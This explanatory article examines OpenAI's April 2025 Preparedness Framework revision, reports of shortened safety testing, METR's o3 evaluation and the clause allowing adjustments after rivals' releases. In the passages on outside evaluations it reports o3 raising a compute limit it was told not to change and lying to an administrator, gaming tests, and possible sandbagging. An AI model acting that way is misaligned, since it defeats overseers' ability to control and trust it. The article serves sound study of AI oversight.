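# TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework revision and shorter safety testing

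## OpenAI's safety rules and testing before April 2025

On 15 April 2025, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had rewritten its Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what protections they need. The headline of TechCrunch's *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* came from a sentence in the company's announcement that left OpenAI free to change its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protections. The change drew attention because it made OpenAI's safety rules depend partly on its competitors, and because the press was also reporting that OpenAI had cut the time its testers were given from months to days.

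TechCrunch's April 2025 articles on OpenAI combine its own reporting with material from other sources. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without the usual safety report, a company spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model", meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and would not get its own report (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Most of the 15 April article describes OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a public document that readers can check. The remark that the change reflected competitive pressure is TechCrunch's interpretation and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The claim that testers had less than a week rests on the Financial Times's reporting, which TechCrunch cited.

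### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out in advance which model abilities would worry it, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing organisation ARC Evals, now called METR, outlined the idea in September 2023 under the name "Responsible Scaling Policies". ARC Evals had already helped Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, write one. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, that December, with a similar structure. Twelve days earlier, Mądry (2023) had told a US Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* that a dedicated Preparedness team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk.

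The framework was voluntary. OpenAI wrote it, applied it to itself and could change it. The company presented it as one way of meeting the "voluntary commitments" on safety it had made in July 2023.

### The December 2023 rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt with catastrophic risk, which the company defined as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tracked four categories of risk and graded each one low, medium, high or critical. Low meant that the category was not yet a significant problem. The other levels, in condensed form, were these:

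| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Greatly speeds up skilled attackers, for example by halving the time key tasks take | Builds valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps existing experts to create a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a new threat, or a person with basic training to create one | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone to create a known one, or does the laboratory work itself through connected equipment |
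| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended machine-learning work that brings self-improvement significantly closer | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely alone |

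OpenAI called these thresholds "speculative", and its example tests for them had the letter X in place of scores. An early review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but found much of it too vague to apply. On persuasion, it complained that nobody had turned "country-wide change agent" into something a tester could measure. This complaint is serious because the release rule depended on the distinction between medium and high.

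Each model was to get two scores in every category, one before mitigations and one after. "Mitigations" was OpenAI's 2023 term for what it later called safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring of use and restricted access. For the first score, testers were to assess the model without these protections, using the most effective prompts they could write and versions of the model with extra training for the particular misuse. For the second, they were to run the same tests with the protections in place.

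OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if every score was high or lower. A high score before mitigation also required the company to tighten security, even if safeguards later lowered the score. This is because someone who steals a model can remove its refusals.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with persuasion, a category it removed from the framework in April 2025. In the example, the Preparedness team tests a newly trained model and finds that its writing sways people as effectively as a country-wide change agent, so its risk before mitigation is rated high. OpenAI may not release the model in that state and must protect it from theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups. The company then adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse political campaign work and close the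 accounts of people who keep asking for it. When the team repeats its tests, the most persuasive text it can get from the model is about as good as an ordinary op-ed. The risk is now rated medium, so OpenAI may release the model. If the rating had stayed high, OpenAI could have continued developing the model but could not have released it.

The released model still has the underlying ability, so a medium score after mitigation is a judgment about the safeguards, and it is only as reliable as the testers' efforts to defeat them. Up to April 2025, OpenAI had apparently never released a model that depended on safeguards to bring a high score down to medium. The company wrote in its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

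*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raised a different objection to the limit on further development, pointing out that a company that stops when a model reaches the critical level has already built a dangerous model. OpenAI's text partly answers this, because the limit also applied when the company forecast that a model would reach that level. In one of its scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and projects that a model still in training will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months, so training stops until the safeguards are ready. The protection this gives depends on how good the forecasts are.

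In its 2023 rules, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic had at the time committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute. But OpenAI's rules set no minimum length for a round of tests, so cutting testing time from months to days would not by itself have broken them. OpenAI also promised independent audits, but it let its own advisory group decide how often they would happen and did not require an outside evaluation for every release.

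### Who advised and who decided

The Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board of directors. The SAG, made up of staff from across OpenAI, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and chair in consultation with the board. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated, made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI stated that the leadership could also act without the SAG, which had no power to "filibuster".

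The people who knew most about a model's dangers could advise against a release but could not block it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* compared this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise but had no veto and the people deciding were under political pressure. It proposed that a risky release should need the consent of all four bodies. The review approved of the board's explicit override but questioned whether directors would hear of a problem in time and feel able to use that power. OpenAI addressed the first concern by sending the board the documents automatically. It did not address the second, and it is hard to see how a written policy could.

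Changes to the framework followed the same process. A team proposing a change had to set out the new wording and the evidence for and against it. The SAG then assessed the proposal, and OpenAI's leadership decided whether to adopt it, without needing agreement from anyone outside the company.

### How testing before release works

Automated tests cost the least. Software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and marks the results, so a developer can run thousands of trials on every new version. OpenAI's 2023 examples include multiple-choice questions drawn from reports of authorised break-ins to computer systems. Such tests measure the danger only indirectly, since answering questions about hacking is easier than hacking.

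Slower methods test the danger more realistically. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to do harm in their field. Another of OpenAI's examples is a controlled comparison in which trained biologists try to write instructions for developing a biological agent, some using only a search engine and others using the model as well. Any difference in the groups' success measures how much the model helps. In 2025, OpenAI called the automated tests "scalable evaluations" and the expert ones "deep dives".

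Outside testing brings in people who did not build the model and have no product to launch. METR, under its earlier name, tested GPT-4 before release. OpenAI later described such work as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods and the company giving them secure access to early versions of the model.

These methods can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not find the right approach. OpenAI accepted this in 2025, writing that it treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had already argued, in its review of the 2023 version, that developers should build a safety margin into their thresholds because no small team can draw out every ability that internet users will after a model's release.

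Testers need time to learn how a model responds and to build scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Laboratory studies take even longer. People who tested GPT-4 found some worrying capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025), citing the Financial Times.

Testers' access to the model can matter as much. A tester who has only the finished product often cannot tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. To find out, the tester needs a version that rarely refuses, and sometimes also needs to train the model further on the dangerous task (fine-tuning). An outside group can do this only if the developer provides the necessary access.

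Developers often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, while they continue to work on the model. If later training makes the model more capable or changes when it refuses, the test results may no longer apply to the version the public gets. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that a former OpenAI technical employee called this bad practice, and that the company considered its checkpoints nearly identical to the final models. Testing a nearly identical checkpoint may be good enough, but outsiders can't confirm the similarity without testing the final model too.

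### Competition and the Musk lawsuit

Complaints about haste at OpenAI began before April 2025. Windows Central mentioned a 2024 report that the company had rushed the launch of its GPT-4o model and left the safety team little time to test it. TechCrunch's 15 April article on the revised framework cited the pressure on commercial developers to release models quickly, accusations that OpenAI had lowered its standards to do so, and late safety reports. It also cited a court filing by 12 former employees who, as TechCrunch put it, argued that a planned restructuring would encourage OpenAI to cut "even more corners" on safety.

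The filing was part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. Goldman (2025) reported on 11 April, in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had asked the court to accept a friend-of-the-court brief from the 12 former employees, most of whom had worked in safety research or policy. They opposed OpenAI's plan to hand control of the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and leave the non-profit as a shareholder.

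The former employees' argument about safety was narrower than TechCrunch's summary of it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it in certain circumstances. The former employees argued that shareholders in control would want the opposite. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes them as writing that the company would have reason to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". This is a prediction about incentives, not evidence of how OpenAI was testing its models in 2025, and the signatories had all left by the end of 2024.

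OpenAI noted in its reply that some of them had moved to competitors. One, Todor Markov of Anthropic, told Goldman that much of Markov's savings was in OpenAI shares and that a win for Musk could be costly. OpenAI said that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, issued on 1 May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. A year later a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit structure.

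## Reports that testing had shrunk from months to days

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, four days before the revised framework came out, the Financial Times became the first to report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models, with fewer resources and less thorough tests than before. Summaries followed the same day, some of them very short, including Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). In Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, Chivers (2025) summarized the change as a cut from months to days.

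People who had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, said they had six months to work on it. The reports of testing lasting only days were mainly about a different model, o3, which was trained to reason at length before it answers and which OpenAI was about to release. Sources put the time for testing o3 at under a week, according to TechBriefly, and one person who was testing the full version called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

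OpenAI's own documents support the six-month figure for GPT-4. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, cites the model's system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. It did not state how long each expert had, but six months fits that timeline.

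The newspaper's sources also had two complaints about method. One was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and not the version it released. The company's system cards support this only in part. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested early checkpoints of that model and then ran a last round of automated tests on the version it launched. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released at the same time. So the final versions did get some testing, but slower work by human experts on GPT-4.5 may have covered only earlier versions.

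The other complaint was about whether OpenAI still tested fine-tuned versions of its models for their use in making biological weapons. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, mentioned such a result only for the older GPT-4o. It was unclear how o1 or o3-mini would perform after the same fine-tuning.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* made a much broader claim, citing researchers inside the company who said that it no longer tested rigorously for such risks at all. That is hard to accept given the GPT-4.5 card, which shows that OpenAI ran a set of chemical and biological tests on the model and rated the risk medium because GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The narrower doubt about fine-tuning remains, because OpenAI listed special prompts and scaffolds among its methods for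 drawing out what GPT-4.5 could do and warned that fine-tuning might bring out more.

Besides defending its checkpoints, OpenAI said that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The Decoder noted that no common standard required fine-tuning, and reported OpenAI's assurance that it followed best practice and documented what it did. But OpenAI had promised tests on fine-tuned models in its December 2023 rules, and a published result for GPT-4o alone does not show that it was still keeping that promise with its newer models. OpenAI did not dispute in any of these replies that testers now had less time.

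### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

The next dispute was over OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", which is a weak reason. OpenAI had used exactly those words about GPT-4.5 in February and still published a system card for it, with risk ratings, test scores and the findings of two outside evaluators. It had therefore not treated frontier status as a requirement for publishing one.

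Some safety scores for GPT-4.1 appeared later, when the model came to ChatGPT. They measured its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported a good score of 0.96 against jailbreaks collected from people, but only 0.23 on an academic test called StrongReject, where GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 and even GPT-4o-mini. A customer deciding whether to build a product on the model would have wanted the StrongReject score at launch.

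No law in the United States or Britain required OpenAI to publish anything. The omission also matters for the argument about testing time, because OpenAI disclosed in its system cards how many days outside evaluators had with GPT-4.5 and o3.

### METR's evaluation of o3

On 16 April TechCrunch reported that METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do without human help, had had little time with o3. Unlike the Financial Times's unnamed sources, METR made its findings public. In its report on o3 and o4-mini, published the same day, METR wrote that it had done the work "over only three weeks". OpenAI put the period at 15 days. The figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, though neither organisation has said so. METR's three weeks may also have included time for analysis after its access ended.

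METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, then have the model attempt the same tasks. The model fails more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

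METR estimated about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and about 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. It found both models more capable than any other public model, and further ahead than it had projected from earlier progress. In *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant compared o3's result with 54 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which was less than two months old. METR had put GPT-4.5 at around 30 minutes in February, but that figure is not directly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

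METR based its time horizon estimate on almost 200 tasks, while its separate test of AI research skills used only five, as a commenter pointed out in *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*. o3 tried to game the test in about 1% of its attempts, and METR scored the successful tricks as zero.

METR tested earlier checkpoints and saw only a subset of OpenAI's internal results, with some context to help interpret them. It also could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. METR noticed no sign of this in o3's outputs, but sandbagging might not show there, and detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

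Based on these results, METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it was less confident in the kind of test it had just run. "Pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", METR wrote, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. OpenAI had included the same warning in the GPT-4.5 card two months earlier. An outside group that measures a model's abilities after training can offer only limited assurance. METR also wanted tests during development, tests for sandbagging, and allowance for abilities that testers are known to miss. More time to test a finished model would therefore have addressed only part of METR's concern.

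Other outside groups also tested o3. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, gave o3 and o4-mini a goal and pushed them hard to pursue it. In one case a model had 100 credits of computing power and was told not to change the limit, but it raised the limit to 500 and then lied about it to a system administrator. Apollo found that both models scored lower for this kind of scheming than the older o1, despite the headline in The Decoder, and it thought catastrophic harm from scheming unlikely. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give a moderately skilled attacker limited help. OpenAI also gave the American and British government AI safety institutes early access.

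### How o3 compares with earlier models

METR had more time with o3 than with several other recent models, whereas it should have had less if OpenAI had just cut its testing time. miclchen compiled the figures below with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. OpenAI's system cards confirm the 7 days for GPT-4.5 and the 15 for o3.

| Model | Released | Time METR had |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 days |
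| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |

METR's testing time had shrunk from months to days by September 2024, and Anthropic gave it no longer. Six days with o1-preview were too few for METR to confidently set an upper limit on what the o1 models could do, because small improvements to its scaffold were still raising their scores and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

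The table omits the full o1 because its testing time is not public. It omits GPT-4o because METR did not write its report on that model for launch day. GPT-4o launched in May 2024, after OpenAI's outside red-teamers had had roughly two and a half months with versions of it, and METR's *Evaluation reports* shows that the METR report appeared only in August. METR published its reports on o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 on the day each model was released.

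METR's three weeks, or at most 15 working days, was still short by a standard that European regulators endorsed soon afterwards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most evaluation methods.

### Anonymous testers and a named one

The Financial Times's claim of under a week and METR's three weeks can both be true, because OpenAI used many testers, inside and outside the company, and could give each a different period. METR's dates show that at least one outside group had longer than a week with o3, but not how much time OpenAI gave any biologists, security specialists or employees among the newspaper's eight sources. The published summaries also do not state how many of the eight had worked on o3.

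The sources' account is hard to check because they are anonymous, but people who depend on OpenAI for work or access have good reason to ask for anonymity. Eight sources is also a large number for a story of this kind, and the one figure that outsiders can compare with documents, the six months for GPT-4, matches them. It is reasonable to believe that some testers had only days with o3, but not that "months to days" describes OpenAI's whole testing programme in the spring of 2025.

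METR's evidence is easier to verify, though METR is not entirely independent of OpenAI. It takes no payment for its evaluations but needs OpenAI's permission to see a model before release. When METR reported on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. If similar terms applied to o3, a public remark that the work took "only" three weeks is more significant than its mild wording suggests.

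### Can automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI's best defence is that days of testing in 2025 could cover what took months in 2022. This is plausible for some tests, because software runs them quickly and an outside group that starts from the developer's results does not have to repeat all the work. METR did something similar with GPT-4.5. It ran quick experiments, found the results consistent with the numbers OpenAI had shared, and called checking a developer's own results a promising approach.

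But automated tests mostly look for problems that people have already thought of. According to the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI tested the model with attacks that red-teamers had devised against o3-mini and another recent product, deep research, instead of hiring people to attack the new model. OpenAI reasoned that these sets were still hard enough to be informative, and they were, since GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to only 51% of one set and 46% of the other. A reused set can measure how well a new model resists old attacks, but it cannot reveal attacks that work only on the new model, which people need time to find.

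Testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's worrying abilities. That is only one case, from a period when everybody was still learning how to test such models, and testers with better tools might have found them sooner. But it is the only direct evidence in these reports of how much a short round of testing can miss, and it counts against OpenAI. Better evidence would come from testers who kept working for months on a model that had already passed a short automated round, and then published what they found.

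## The April 2025 revision and the clause about rivals

TechCrunch's 15 April article led with OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements after a rival's release, and quoted the company's assurance that its safeguards would stay strong even then. It also reported that OpenAI was relying more on automated tests and would sort models by two levels of capability. The quotations are accurate, but they come from OpenAI's announcement, which only summarizes the framework. The rule itself is in section 4.3, "Marginal risk", which means the risk a model adds to what the world already faces.

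The rule concerns models with High capability, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, or Critical capability, which opens a new kind of route. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions. The two versions of the rule differ in several places:

| | Announcement | Section 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival releases a "high-risk system" without comparable safeguards | A rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards |
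| First step | OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed | OpenAI rigorously confirms that the trigger has occurred |
| What OpenAI may change | Its "requirements" | The safeguards it requires in that area of capability |
| Overall risk of severe harm | No meaningful increase | No meaningful increase |
| Openness | OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment |
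| Remaining safeguards | "At a level more protective" | More protective than the rival's |
| Evidence | None mentioned | OpenAI shares information to validate its claim to be more protective |

### How the clause works

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide someone with basic training through making a known biological weapon, and users easily get around its refusals. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the model has High capability and that its safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's own commitments require. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards against biological misuse, but not those against hacking. To do so, it would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

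The sentence TechCrunch quoted from the announcement leaves out the duty to share information, so the clause looks looser than it is. But it also leaves out the comparison with the rival, so readers can't see how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI would need very few to be more protective.

The full text is also broader than TechCrunch's headline about rivals that "release" dangerous AI, since it covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. OpenAI would find it hard to confirm rigorously what a rival's unreleased model can do. Section 4.3 does not require an outside body to check any of these judgments, and OpenAI did not specify who would receive the information it promised to share.

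### A possible second route

Under Section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards for a release by considering how capable the model is, what harm it could do and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of the safeguards on those models.

This could let OpenAI take a rival's behaviour into account without meeting the conditions in section 4.3. The SAG has to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI set no numerical threshold for that. If rivals had already released dangerous models, the group might accept weaker safeguards as sufficient. Because OpenAI would not have formally lowered its standard, it would not have to announce an adjustment or show that it was still more protective than the rival.

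Section 4.3 can also be read more strictly. It allows lower requirements "only if" its conditions hold, so OpenAI could treat those conditions as binding whenever a rival's conduct affects the outcome, though nothing in section 4.2 confirms this. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases and information about the safeguards on models above the High threshold, which might reveal use of the second route, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes.

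### Do the conditions prevent a race to the bottom?

The clause's effect depends heavily on what counts as a "meaningful" rise in risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's release raises the chance of a severe biological attack from 0.1% to 1.0% a year, and OpenAI estimates that relaxing its own safeguards would add another 0.05 percentage points. That addition is a twentieth of the new baseline, which might not seem meaningful, but half of the old one.

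OpenAI would add the same danger in both comparisons, 0.05 percentage points or a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe each year. That danger does not become more acceptable because a rival has done something worse. A better argument for the clause is that attackers who can already use the rival's model have less need of OpenAI's, so relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds less risk than it would have before. The 0.05 points would then be the added risk after accounting for the attackers' alternatives. Whether it is worth accepting depends on what legitimate users gain from lighter safeguards, which the test in section 4.3 does not include.

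Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, doubted that the added risk would often be negligible. For misuse not to increase, attackers would have to know that the rival's model is the dangerous one, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues called the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents are a separate problem. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using such models, whatever a rival has released.

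Small increases can also add up. Suppose developers treat a 5% rise in risk as not meaningful and make ten such adjustments, each measured against the risk after the previous one. The yearly risk in the example then rises from 1.0% to about 1.63%, even though no single rise counted as meaningful. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI could reduce it by always measuring from the same starting point, but section 4.3 does not specify a starting point.

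The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a firmer limit. If every developer followed it honestly, none would weaken its safeguards to the level of the worst developer's. But the worst developer would still determine how far the others could lower theirs, and if it weakened its safeguards again, they could follow.

Honest mistakes are likely too, because developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stronger protections as a precaution because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are harder to judge because companies keep some of them secret. Developers sometimes cooperate on tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and such cooperation would make the required confirmation more credible.

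### Critics and defenders of the clause

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said in response to the clause that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. OpenAI can reply that it wrote the requirement to stay ahead of the rival on safety to avoid such a race. This reply answers the charge that OpenAI would copy a reckless competitor, but not the objection that a competitor's recklessness should not lower OpenAI's standards at all.

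Two reviewers who distrust OpenAI still defended the clause. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the section on marginal risk good because a public promise to stay more protective and share evidence is better than no promise, and might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But Stein-Perlman did not trust the company to keep the promise. Stein-Perlman thought the framework as a whole showed clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to models that might act against OpenAI's wishes when used inside the company. The main complaint was that OpenAI said little about how much evidence of safety would be enough.

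In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a developer would gain less from recklessly releasing a dangerous model if its competitors were then free to follow, and that OpenAI would be drawing public attention to the developer's conduct. This incentive works only if developers agree on what counts as dangerous, and two developers could each call the other reckless. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to name the rival and explain what it had done wrong. He also wanted a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's and that it had all of the rival's protections and more. These changes would address most of the problems with verification, but OpenAI's text includes none of them.

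### Similar clauses at other developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar clauses before OpenAI did. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in October 2024 the company adopted a broader version much like OpenAI's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their models with competitors' in some way, according to Williams and colleagues, although Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used less direct language.

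Google DeepMind removed the February sentence in September 2025 but kept a provision for adjusting security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that version and updated their page in April 2026, so the current wording may differ.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a policy that had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The person who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic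 had always been able to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, defends this approach on collective action grounds. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause instead starts from strict safeguards and allows exceptions when a rival is careless. OpenAI's rule is stronger on paper because the company has to justify each exception.

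### New levels and categories

OpenAI replaced its four risk levels with two, explaining that "low" and "medium" had played no practical part in its decisions. It also introduced five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three Tracked Categories met them, with thresholds that amount to the following:

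| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat itself through connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
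| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse before release, while one in self-improvement requires only tighter security. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz objected that several months of progress at five times the normal speed would produce at least three new generations of models before OpenAI recognised that it had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's definition also includes an earlier warning sign, an AI agent better than human research scientists, but that is also very hard to meet.

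OpenAI moved other dangers into Research Categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. These dangers are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Mowshowitz accepted the change for nuclear threats but thought autonomy and self-replication were developing too quickly to leave without thresholds.

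Goldman and Kahn contrasted the new rules with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk". The 2023 rules applied that limit only to a model's score after safeguards, which could lower a high score to medium. Mowshowitz therefore called the treatment of High models "not a functional change", but he criticised the new wording as a retreat.

OpenAI did change how it judges safeguards. Under the old rules, it repeated its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now called flawed. Stein-Perlman agreed, because safeguards often work when a tester just asks for something dangerous but fail against a determined attacker. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, for example by having specialists try to defeat it. This is a better test, but the new standard for passing, "sufficiently minimize", is vaguer than the old one, "medium".

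Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. Section 4.3 covers Critical capability, so this is possible, but only under the conditions described above. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Automated tests and fine-tuning

Every model the framework covers must undergo automated tests. If the results stay below warning levels set in advance, the SAG may recommend no further action. Experts conduct slower "deep dives" when the SAG requests them. OpenAI described these as periodic checks on the automated tests, so it can release a model under the framework without a new round of expert testing. This makes a testing period of days easier to defend under the written rules, but it doesn't make the shorter period safer.

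OpenAI also narrowed its 2023 promise to test fine-tuned models. It now asked for tests to use a version that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds, and mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when it plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". "Quietly" is fair, because the framework's list of twelve key changes describes this one as "more detail" on testing and does not mention the lost commitment.

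Ordinary users cannot retrain a model on OpenAI's servers unless the company lets them, and OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can require a new assessment. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model without permission, so these safeguards depend on OpenAI's security.

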